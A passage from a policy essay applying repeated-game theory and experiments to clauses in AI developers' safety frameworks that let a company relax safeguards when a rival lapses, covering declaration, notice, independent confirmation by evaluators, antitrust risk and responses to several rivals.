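The experiment more directly suggests that drafters should specify a punishment severe enough to make cheating unprofitable. When players had to choose their threats from a menu, they named the medium price as the punishment in 90% of threats, which was too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Players who received one of these threats broke their agreements 65% of the time, compared with 56% for everyone else. In open chat, players named the low price in every explicit threat, and these threats were the most effective messages they sent.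 OpenAI's promise to adjust "accordingly" doesn't specify a punishment.

Weak evidence also suggests that people play something close to a credible version of tit-for-tat without being told to. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* and found that a similar strategy, which players can sustain in equilibrium, explains most of the behaviour that the original study had attributed to tit-for-tat. At the highest benefit of cooperation, though, that behaviour accounted for only 4% to 7% of players when errors occurred.

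### Talking to a rival under antitrust law

Developers that settle a lapse by talking to each other face an antitrust risk. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from the European Commission's 1985 wood pulp decision. According to the document, Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, would respect the Spanish producer ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere, and would reconsider if it did not. This has the form of a competitor-conditional clause, with prices in place of safeguards. Cooper and Kühn describe the bans on price fixing in the American Sherman Act and in Article 101 of the European Union's treaty as, in effect, bans on such conversations. They also conclude that authorities should worry most about messages that lay out a punishment for breaking an agreement, as a good competitor clause does.

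An understanding about safeguards isn't price fixing, and American and EU law both generally leave some room to defend other kinds of agreement by their benefits, through the "rule of reason" in American courts and an exemption within Article 101 in the EU. But safeguards use computing power and delay releases, so an agreement to keep them can look like an agreement to produce less. Lawyers have raised this risk about the large AI companies, which disagree about whether they need an exemption.

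Penance lowers this risk somewhat because it gives rivals less to discuss. Each developer can publish its rule and apply it alone, and the injured developer has no wish to cancel the penance, so there is nothing to negotiate. The two still have to exchange evidence that safeguards are back in place, but they could send it through an auditor or a regulator and leave out prices, customers and release dates. If the clause measures the penance in months instead of release cycles, they have no need to discuss release dates.

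## Declaring and justifying a relaxation, with notice

If rivals can't safely settle a lapse in private, they have to learn from public documents when one of them has relaxed its safeguards, and why. The existing texts tend not to distinguish clearly between three duties. Declaring a relaxation means stating that the developer has lowered its safeguards. Justifying it means giving reasons, with evidence that outsiders can check. Giving notice means telling everyone about the change before it takes effect. A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it could declare a relaxation months after starting it and never explain why.

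### What each duty does in the repeated game

A declaration helps a rival tell a response from a new cut in safeguards. If A falls 20 points short and each developer keeps matching half of the other's latest shortfall, the shortfalls add up to 40 points. If B declares that it is responding to A, and A's clause leaves such responses unanswered, the total stops at 30 points. Under exact matching, a declaration stops the total at 40 points, and without one it would grow without limit.

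A declaration also helps when B wrongly believes that A has lapsed, which is the case where contrite tit-for-tat fails. If B has to state which lapse it is responding to, A learns what B believes and can offer evidence against it.

However, if nobody responds to a declared relaxation, B could invent a lapse by A and relax without consequence. Having to justify the relaxation makes this riskier, because others can check the justification. Suppose A responds only if someone exposes the pretext, which happens with probability q. For each point that B relaxes, it saves an amount proportional to c and expects to lose an amount proportional to qδbm. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, B gains nothing from the pretext if q is at least 0.74 when A matches half of the cut, or at least 0.37 when A matches all of it. A clause should therefore set a more severe response to an exposed pretext than to an ordinary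 lapse.

Notice gives the rival time to repair its lapse, or to show that there wasn't one, before anyone lowers a safeguard in response. But it delays the response, and under a badly drafted clause the notice itself could trigger another developer's relaxation. Anthropic's 2024 footnote applied to a rival that was "on track" to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so a rival's notice that it would relax its safeguards could have triggered the footnote before the relaxation began. A clause should not count an announced relaxation as a lapse until it starts.

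### Whether rivals can believe one another

Talk is cheap, and a developer could lie in a declaration as easily as it could cut its safeguards. Economists have nonetheless found that talk can help when players see different evidence. In the main example of Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, firms can't observe their rivals' secret price cuts. Each sees only its own sales, which also vary by chance, so a firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while the others don't. This is closer to the position of AI developers than Green and Porter's market, where every firm sees the same price. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have seen, and prove folk theorems for them. (A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes.)

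Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies the same kind of game and points out that a player won't want to report something if the sanction it triggers also hurts that player. In the model here, A would lose 3.8 by reporting a lapse that led both developers to drop their safeguards for two rounds, so it would rather say nothing. A profits from penance, however, so it may be too eager to report unless the clause makes it give away most of that profit.

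Compte finds that a group of at least three players may be able to detect cheating without a report from everyone, so one player's silence matters less. His result for two players is weaker, though they can almost always approximate an efficient outcome.

Compte also finds that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by delaying their reports. Intuitively, evidence from several rounds is more reliable than evidence from one, so players punish by mistake less often. This is a reason for AI developers to exchange evidence on fixed dates rather than announce every suspicion as it arises. But the delay also has a drawback, explained in the next part.

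The most relevant experiment is by Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*. In it, 312 participants in Nottingham played the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in which the computer reversed one intended move in eight and players saw only their partner's actual move. In half of the sessions, each player also had to send a message stating which move they had chosen, and could lie.

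| | Benefit of cooperation 1.5 times its cost | Benefit twice its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round, no messages | 39% | 47% |
| Cooperated in the first round, with messages | 28% | 60% |
| Messages that matched the sender's intention | 68% | 78% |
| Defections excused as accidents that really were accidents | 8% | 24% |
| Cooperated after a partner's first excused defection | 31% | 52% |
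| Cooperated after a second excused defection in a row | 7% | 16% |
| Cooperated after an admitted defection | 14% | 29% |

In the last row, as in the row for a first excused defection, the partner had cooperated in the round before.

Messages raised cooperation when cooperation was worth more and seem to have lowered it when it was worth less, although the fall from 39% to 28% is just short of statistical significance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim of good intentions isn't credible when cooperation isn't worthwhile, and may make players more suspicious. The model here uses b = 3, which is on the favourable side. If relaxation hurts a rival by only 1.5 times what it saves, declarations might do harm.

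Most messages were honest, but most excuses were false, because players who had defected on purpose had the most reason to claim an accident. Players who admitted a deliberate defection were forgiven less than those who claimed an accident. A company that openly declares a relaxation could fare worse than one that calls it a technical fault. To reverse this, the clause must not trigger a further relaxation in reply to one that was declared and justified, and it must treat a hidden relaxation as an unprovoked cut if it is discovered.

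Bare statements were also easy to exploit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, players who always defected while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 points per round, the most of any group, compared with 0.26 for those who always defected and admitted it. Arechar and colleagues also cite an experiment on price competition by Andersson and Wengström (2007), in which free messages could damage cooperation and costly ones improved it. Both results favour requiring evidence, which is costly to assemble and harder to fake than a one-line message. Unlike the Nottingham players, developers often can't see each other's real moves, so they may learn more from a declaration but will also find it harder to catch a lie.

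### The price of delay

Under partial matching, a rival that cuts its safeguards loses δbm in the following round for every 1 it saves. If the response comes k rounds later than that, the loss shrinks to δᵏ⁺¹bm. The cut still doesn't pay if

δᵏ⁺¹bm ≥ c

| Extra rounds before the response | B's loss for each 1 it saves (m = 0.5, δ = 0.9) | Lowest matching rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.37 |
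| 1 | 1.22 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

A response delayed by two extra rounds still deters, but one delayed by three does not. If b is 2.5, the response deters only if the delay is at most one extra round. If a company thinks each round has about a 50% chance of being the last (δ of about 0.48), a response delayed by even one extra round won't deter it, whatever the matching rate.

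This allowance has to cover notice and every other delay, including the time to discover a lapse, investigate it and approve a response. If A learns of B's lapse a full cycle late, it has used one of the two rounds before it starts to draft an announcement. A notice period should therefore be measured in days. With a six-month cycle, 30 days of notice reduces B's loss from 1.35 to about 1.33, and 90 days reduces it to 1.28.

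Patient players can still cooperate when they learn of each other's moves late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to games in which information about others' moves arrives after a random lag, or sometimes never. It does so with strategies in which players deliberately delay their responses. The theorem assumes very patient players, so it doesn't cover an AI company that expects the race to end soon.

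### Repairing a lapse during the notice period

If a rival can cancel the response by repairing its lapse before the notice runs out, it can repeatedly cut safeguards without penalty. Suppose A gives one round of notice. B drops its safeguards in round 1, receives the notice in round 2, restores them at once and faces no response. If B does this every other round, it averages 2.5 a round to A's 0.5, just as it would against tit-for-two-tats. With two rounds of notice, B can go without safeguards in two rounds out of three. B then averages 2.67 and A averages 0, which is no better for A than if neither had safeguards.

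With one round of notice, A must therefore still relax by at least 41 points after a complete one-round cut, even if the cut has been repaired. If A's normal response is 50 points, it can reduce that by less than a fifth to reward the repair. To offer a bigger reward, a drafter would need a harsher response to unrepaired lapses. A harsher response is less dangerous if rivals do not relax in answer to declared responses, because the chain of relaxations then stops after one step.

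The consequence could also be something other than a relaxation. B would have to lose at least 1.23 from it to be deterred from a complete cut if it came after one round of notice, compared with 1.11 if it came immediately. Publishing the evidence might be enough against a company whose customers care about safety. Alternatively, a clause can allow repair without penalty only for small and rare lapses, as the 30-day repair clause drafted earlier does.

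The remaining consequence should grow with the length of the lapse before the notice. If B went without safeguards for three rounds before A found out, it saved 2.71 in round-1 terms, and it keeps all of that even if it repairs the lapse promptly. To cancel the gain in two rounds, A would have to cut its own safeguards by about 72 points, which a fixed minimum of 50 wouldn't allow. Long, hidden lapses are therefore better handled by a regulator or through publicity.

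If there was no lapse, A should drop its response entirely. This is the most valuable thing notice can do. If A misreads B by 20 points and responds without notice, the shortfalls at m = 0.5 add up to 20 points, even though nobody had cut anything. If B can disprove the claim within the notice period, they add up to zero. A drafter could write:

"We will announce a relaxation at least 30 days before it starts, naming the rival, the lapse, our evidence, the safeguards affected and the end date. If the rival shows there was no lapse, we will cancel the relaxation. If it repairs the lapse before the relaxation starts, we will relax by 40% of its shortfall instead of 50%."

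At δ = 0.9, B still loses about 1.06 for each 1 it saves by making a complete cut and repairing it within the 30 days, so the reduced response narrowly deters the cut. If b might be well below 3, the drafter should start from a higher rate.

### What the companies' policies and the law require

Both companies' texts contain a form of declaration, and Anthropic's also requires a fairly detailed justification. Neither text requires notice.

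OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, but the information it promises to share supports only the claim that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It could therefore leave out its evidence that the rival lapsed. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI redact or summarise what it publishes about its models and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. A rival trying to judge whether the adjustment was a real response or a pretext would get much less information than is available inside OpenAI.

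Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy departures from the protections described in its last Risk Report, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". These come out every three to six months, so a relaxation that began just after one report could remain undeclared for almost a full round in the model. Anthropic has a faster deadline when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. It then has to publish an analysis within 30 days, and a drafter could apply the same deadline to lowered safeguards.

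Anthropic's rules on marginal risk do more to deter a pretext. The company must publish its comparison with competitors and, if marginal risk plays a major role, get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so executives have to persuade people who don't run the business day to day. But this approval doesn't serve as notice, and it can come after the fact because Risk Reports also cover decisions to use models internally that the company made between reports.

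A developer can also relax its commitments by amending its policy. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no advance notice. Version 3.0 appeared on its website on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. The company's list of past versions links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the version that dropped the pause commitment. A comprehensive rewrite is hard to mark up, but it is also the kind of change rivals most need to understand.

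California's SB 53 comes closest to a legal duty to justify a relaxation. A large developer that materially modifies its published framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change, so nobody gets advance warning. The duty also covers only changes to the text, so a company that uses a competitor clause already in its framework presumably doesn't have to justify doing so under this rule. A legislator could fix this by extending the duty to any use of an exception. SB 53 also requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, but these go to the state and don't inform rivals.

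In the European Union, the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for systemic risk. The model's capability triggers this notice, so a developer that later lowered the model's safeguards would not have to notify the Commission again under this rule. Under the code of practice, as published in July 2025, signatories are also expected to record how and why they have changed their frameworks, and to give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days of confirming it.

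| Text | Declaration | Justification | Notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Public acknowledgement, no deadline | Only that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | Not required |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Usually in the next report | Comparison with competitors and its role in the decision, with possible redactions | Not required |
| Anthropic, policy amendments | New version and changelog | Summary of the changes | Can be zero days |
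| California, SB 53 | Modified framework | Required | None; due within 30 days afterwards |
| EU code of practice | Updated framework, to the AI Office | Record of how and why it changed | None; due within five business days afterwards |

### Telling attackers and telling rivals

Declaring weaker safeguards could help attackers choose a target. This is a serious problem for weight security, because outsiders usually can't see how well a company protects its weights and a declaration would tell them. But the fixed minimum already excludes weight security from relaxation. A declaration reveals less about misuse filters on a public model, since anyone with an account can test them. Determined attackers will probably find a weakness without help, so the declaration would mostly inform less determined ones.

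A developer can also limit what it reveals. Rivals need to know which area and type of safeguard the relaxation affects, roughly how large it is, what prompted it and when it ends. They don't need a filter's settings or the kinds of attack that now get through. Anthropic already redacts information that could help someone cause harm, but commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aiming to explain it briefly. A regulator could receive the full version. A company that can't describe a relaxation even in outline without endangering the public has a good reason not to make it.

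Advance notice gives attackers time to prepare, but it gives governments and other defenders the same time. Notice is probably worth giving when outsiders can act on the warning, for example by watching for attacks on a particular kind of software. The case for it is weaker in biology, where preparing a defence can take far longer than 30 days.

The other objection is that a declaration shows every rival that the norm has broken, which was GovAI's worry about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiments also contributed less as they saw contributions fall, and a public declaration ensures that everyone sees the relaxation.

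If nobody declares relaxations, however, rivals have to guess how strong each other's safeguards are, and they may guess too low. With a reliable duty to declare, they could presume that a company that has announced nothing has kept its safeguards. If this halved a 10-point underestimate between developers that each match half of the other's shortfall, each would keep 5 more points of safeguards in every round. The benefit depends on the duty covering all relaxations and on companies obeying it, which is doubtful while they assess their own compliance.

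The wording of a declaration also affects whether rivals lower their own safeguards. Saying "Safeguards like these are no longer realistic" encourages every developer to lower theirs. A rival with intact safeguards has no reason to change anything if the declaration reads "We have relaxed this safeguard until 1 June because of this lapse, and our full standard still applies." Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was closer to the first example, since it moved some protections permanently into recommendations for the industry.

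A declaration can also attract too little attention. GovAI expects that a Risk Report justifying deployment despite an unacceptably high risk would provoke a much weaker reaction than a pause. Customers and legislators may never hear of such a report, even though rivals and attackers will read it closely. A developer that relaxes its safeguards should announce the change separately, in a short statement that a non-specialist can follow, and leave the evidence to the longer report.

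## Independent confirmation that the trigger was met

A developer can announce in full and on time that it is relaxing its safeguards and still be wrong about its rival. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards also decides whether the trigger has been met.

A trigger like OpenAI's is met only if a rival's system crosses the capability threshold, its safeguards are weaker than the developer's own, and both are true in the same capability area. A developer that is 90% sure of each of these three points, based on separate evidence, is only 73% sure that the trigger has been met.

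### What outsiders can test

Anyone with an account can measure much of what a released model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran models on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and most of its scores closely matched those the developers had reported. Outsiders can also attack a released model's filters. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, testers who tried to get around the model's restrictions obtained "answers that should have been prevented".

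If an attack gets a rival's model to give expert help with a pathogen, it shows both that the model has a dangerous capability and that its filter in that area is weak. Testers still have to run the same attack on the accusing developer's model, because the clause depends on whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and both models may fail. A failed attack shows less, since the filter may be hiding a dangerous capability. To measure that capability, testers need a version without filters, which only the rival can give them.

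Outsiders also cannot check a rival's weight security, monitoring during training, internal use or unreleased models without its consent. That is a large gap, because OpenAI's clause covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the recent speed-up in AI progress is visible only to people who can count the companies' unreleased models.

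A rival's refusal to cooperate does not prove a lapse, because careful companies also refuse inspections to protect their trade secrets. Suppose 10% of suspected rivals have lapsed, and that 90% of those refuse an inspection, compared with 30% of the innocent ones. A refusal then raises the probability of a lapse from 10% to 25%, which justifies further investigation but is a poor reason to relax safeguards.

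### How much one check proves

Suppose again that 10% of suspected breaches are real and that a check is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 suspicions, the check confirms 9 of the 10 real ones and wrongly confirms 9 of the 90 false ones, so a confirmed suspicion has even odds of being real. If a second, independent and equally accurate check examines those 18 cases, it confirms about 8.1 of the real ones and 0.9 of the false ones, so a suspicion that passes both checks is real 90% of the time.

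More checks also mean more missed breaches, which weakens the threat. The table assumes that outsiders check B every round and that A matches half of any confirmed shortfall (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9). The last column accounts for A sometimes punishing B when B has done nothing.

| What counts as confirmation | Real cuts confirmed | Careful rounds wrongly confirmed | Chance that a confirmed suspicion is real | B's loss for each 1 it saves |
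|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.08 |
| Two out of two | 81% | 1% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Two out of three | 97% | 3% | 79% | 1.27 |
| Three out of three | 73% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.98 |

The second check does not weaken deterrence, because it removes as many undeserved punishments as deserved ones. Requiring three out of three makes cutting safeguards slightly profitable. Two out of three deters best and is the only rule in the table that deters at b = 2.5, but it wrongly confirms a breach almost three times as often as two out of two. Since a wrong confirmation lowers safeguards needlessly, two out of two is the better standard as long as the drafter is fairly confident about b.

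These figures depend on the checks being independent. If the second evaluator works from the same documents as the first and repeats the first evaluator's answer half the time, the chance of a real breach after two positive results is only 63%. The figures also depend on who picks the evaluator. If the accuser picks one that wrongly confirms 30% of false suspicions, the chance of a real breach after one positive result is 25%.

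A developer can also commission checks on a rival until one comes back positive. If each check has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent rival, seven independent checks have a 52% chance of producing at least one false positive. A clause should therefore require the developer to disclose every check it commissioned, including those that cleared the rival. Such a rule would make OpenAI's promise to confirm "rigorously" more credible.

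### Why both sides need to see the same verdict

Accuracy is only one reason for an outside verdict. Game theorists distinguish three kinds of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees what the other did. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same unreliable evidence, such as the market price in Green and Porter's cartel model. Under private monitoring, each player has its own unreliable evidence and doesn't know what the other has seen.

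Private monitoring undermines threats. Suppose A and B both keep full safeguards, and each plans to relax them if it receives evidence that the other has cut its own. If A receives such evidence, it will conclude that the evidence is probably wrong, because it expects B to be keeping its safeguards. B doesn't know that A received it, so if A relaxes, B will see an unprovoked cut and respond. A therefore does better by ignoring the evidence. But if B can work this out, it knows that A will ignore real cuts as well.

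Theorists have found ways around this, but the resulting strategies are delicate. In one, each player responds to bad news at random, just often enough that the other does equally well by cooperating or cheating, so neither has to guess what the other has seen. In the model here, with evidence that is wrong 10% of the time, A would have to be 46 percentage points more likely to keep its safeguards after good news than after bad, a rule no company could put in a safety policy.

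Public evidence makes disputes simpler to settle even when it is wrong. Suppose A misreads B once and both play strict tit-for-tat. In the model at δ = 0.9, B loses about 11 in the feud that follows. If an outside body had issued the mistaken verdict publicly, and both clauses ruled out retaliation against a response to such a verdict, B would lose 3 and there would be no feud. Contrite tit-for-tat, which breaks down when the two sides disagree about who was at fault, would also work again, because the verdict would settle that question for both.

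Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how the type of monitoring affects cooperation. They had 206 people at New York University play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, with a 10% chance that the game would end after each round. One group saw their partner's actual moves. The other two groups saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. In the public version, each player saw the signals about both players, so they knew when a false signal had made them look like a cheater. In the private version, each player saw only the signal about their partner. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups, with the benefit of cooperation at 3.8 times its cost.

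| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Returned to cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share using strategies that tolerate a bad signal | 33% | 48% | 51% |

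The first two rows cover the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. Players cooperated most under public monitoring. The gap over private monitoring was statistically significant in the first round, but the 12-point gap across all rounds was not. Players also coped with private evidence far better than the theory suggests, mainly by tolerating a single bad signal. Under private monitoring, one of the most common strategies was to keep a running count of good and bad signals, and another was to stop cooperating permanently after three bad signals in a row. The published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concludes that such changes of strategy reduce the damage from noise.

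The experiment therefore gives only modest support for a shared verdict. But private evidence was easier to rely on in the experiment than it is in AI development. The signals were wrong equally often in both directions, players knew the error rate, and after each game they saw everything both sides had done. Developers have a motive to believe the worst of each other and may never find out they were mistaken.

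Cartel members had money at stake, and some shared their evidence with one another. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on the makers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins, who went to great lengths to let one another see their sales figures. Other cartels had industry associations collect the information.

### Who could confirm a trigger

At the end of 2026, no body has the job of telling one AI developer whether another has allowed its safeguards to weaken, though several could do part of it.

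The government institutes are the most financially independent of the companies. Their 2024 test compared Claude with two OpenAI models, so they have experience comparing developers. But according to FedScoop, the American institute's access depended on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered testing before and after release. A rival that has not signed such an agreement can withhold its unreleased models, and a government may be reluctant to say publicly that one of its own leading companies is careless.

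METR has the deepest access of any outside group. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October 2026 six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about the company's risks and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the company's models.

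*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined one of Anthropic's assessments using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator can't serve as a confirmer if the accused company can block publication, because the company could suppress a verdict against itself.

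Embedded evaluators also see only the company that hosts them, so a team inside Anthropic could help OpenAI confirm a lapse at Anthropic but couldn't tell Anthropic anything about OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Even with teams inside both companies, someone would have to combine their findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Whoever compared the findings would need both companies' consent, and the companies would have to give it before either accused the other.

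Redactions are a further difficulty. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish accepted, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a dispute over a trigger, a competitor is the reader who most wants the evidence, so the accused company would have the same reason to withhold it. A verdict without the evidence is enough to settle the dispute if both sides trust the body that issues it.

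The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, provides for an external auditor. An auditor that a company hires to examine its own controls would presumably report to that company and have no duty to answer a rival's question. CNA notes the wider worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A law could remove that choice by having a regulator register auditors and assign them to cases, with all developers sharing the cost. Amodei has proposed legislation whose requirements include auditing and embedded evaluators, and such a rule could be part of it.

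### Whether perplexity could serve as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it can't tell whether other labs follow comparable standards. It gave as an example its own pause in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for perplexity as a common measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company reports log-perplexity on text its models weren't trained on, and lower is better. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants a shared limit until developers reach a monitoring milestone.

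For now, outsiders can't verify these numbers because OpenAI measured them on its own internal codebase. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data. But Microsoft had OpenAI's permission, and its model happens to split text into tokens (the word fragments that a model predicts) in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access a special case.

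Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, with a total error of 200 units. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and a recent frontier model, even though the two models predict equally well. Suleyman suggests dividing by bytes rather than tokens, which gives both models the same score, and using new test data available to all the labs.

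A neutral body could keep that test data secret and run every developer's model on it. It would still need to know that each developer had submitted its strongest model, because under a shared limit a developer gains by looking less capable. Only someone with access to the developer's training records could rule out that it had submitted a weaker one.

Even a verified perplexity score would settle only part of one of the three points in a trigger. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and thezvi observes that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of what changed in between. The score also doesn't distinguish ability in biology from ability in cybersecurity. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI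 Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. A confirmer could use perplexity to decide which models to examine more closely, but would need tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards to confirm that the trigger was met.

### When the confirmer is slow, timid or at risk

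METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, with the company's cooperation. That is less than half of a six-month release cycle, and a delay that short weakens the threat of a response only slightly. An outside assessor that starts without an access agreement could easily take a year to negotiate one, and by then a half-sized response would barely deter competitors.

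A confirmer that is too cautious does more harm than one that is slow. If A matches half of B's shortfall, the threat works only if the confirmer catches at least 74% of real cuts, even if it never accuses anyone wrongly. A body that demands near certainty might confirm one in four, and B would then lose only 0.34 for each 1 it saved. A confirmer could easily become this cautious, because a wrong accusation brings legal threats and a missed lapse usually brings nothing. Even good access can leave much room for doubt. METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis.

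The confirmer could publish a probability instead of a yes or no, which would make it easier to admit doubt without staying silent. The clause would still need a default for cases where no answer arrives. A drafter could write:

"We will relax a safeguard only if two outside evaluators, neither chosen nor paid by us alone, separately find it at least 80% likely that a rival's model crosses our threshold and that its safeguards in the same area perform worse than ours on the same tests. If either has not done so within 90 days, we will keep our safeguards and publish what they found."

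This default weakens deterrence somewhat whenever the evaluators hesitate. It is still the better choice because relaxing safeguards would certainly endanger the public, while its deterrent value is uncertain. Publication keeps some pressure on a rival that has stalled the inquiry. If the evaluators' silence permitted a relaxation, an accuser would benefit from picking a case too unclear to decide.

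The confirmer's legal liability needs to be settled in advance. A company could lose customers over a finding that its safeguards are weak and sue the confirmer, and an AI developer can afford a longer lawsuit than a nonprofit can. Developers could agree to cover the confirmer's legal costs jointly and give up the right to sue over findings made in good faith, or a law could give registered auditors the same protection. The confirmer can also lower its risk by reporting test results, such as the share of attacks that got through, and leaving judgments like "reckless" to others.

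A body that holds several companies' secrets would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A confirmer can reduce the risk of theft by running its tests on the developers' own premises and taking away only the results.

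## Responding to one rival or to several

An evaluator that wrongly faults a careful company one time in twenty will fairly often make that mistake when it checks six companies. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI, so a drafter has to decide how many of them must fall short before the clause applies.

However careful the other rivals are, a single less careful one is enough to permit a relaxation under section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework and to lift the duty to match careful rivals in Anthropic's appendix.

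A clause that permits relaxation could respond to any one rival, to at least k of n rivals, to the average rival, or to an average weighted by model capability or market share.

To compare them, suppose there are six developers, so each has five rivals. Full safeguards still lower a developer's payoff by c = 1, and it still gains b = 3 if all its rivals keep theirs, but that gain is now split equally, at 0.6 per rival. If all six keep full safeguards, each earns 2 a round. If one drops its safeguards, it earns 3 and the others earn 1.4 each.

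### False triggers

Suppose an outside body checks all six developers every round and wrongly faults each careful developer 5% of the time. If all six are careful, the chance of at least one false finding in a round is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The chance of two or more is 3.3%, and of three or more 0.2%.

The problem is much worse if each developer judges its five rivals for itself instead of relying on a shared verdict. That makes 30 judgements a round, with a 79% chance that at least one is wrong. If developers relax their safeguards only after judging that two rivals have lapsed, the chance that any of them relaxes by mistake falls to about 13%.

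These figures assume the errors are independent. If a fifth of them come from a test flaw that makes every developer look careless at once, the shared body wrongly faults three or more developers in about 1.1% of rounds, five times as often as before. Requiring more lapses doesn't help against that kind of error.

Matching the least careful rival also turns random measurement errors into a consistent bias. Suppose a developer's estimate of each rival's safeguards is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five is too low, so the lowest estimate nearly always understates a rival's safeguards. At a matching rate of 0.5, all six developers would settle about 9 points below full safeguards, even though none had made an initial cut. Averaging the estimates cancels most of this error.

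### What a lone defector loses

If the others match the least careful rival, all five respond to a lone defector. The defector loses 5 × 0.6 × m, or 3m, the same as with two developers, so a matching rate of 0.37 still deters it.

However, the cascade is larger with six developers than with two. If one developer slips by 20 points and m is 0.5, the other five each relax by 10 points in the next round. They then respond to one another, even though the first developer has repaired its lapse. The shortfalls over all rounds add up to 130 points, compared with 40 for two developers. If each developer declares its response and nobody responds to a declared response, the total for six is 70.

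If the others respond to the average rival, the same slip leads to a total of only 40 points. But a complete cut by one developer lowers the average by only a fifth, so each of the others relaxes by m/5 and the defector loses 0.6m. At δ = 0.9, deterring it would require

m ≥ 5/(0.9 × 3) ≈ 1.85
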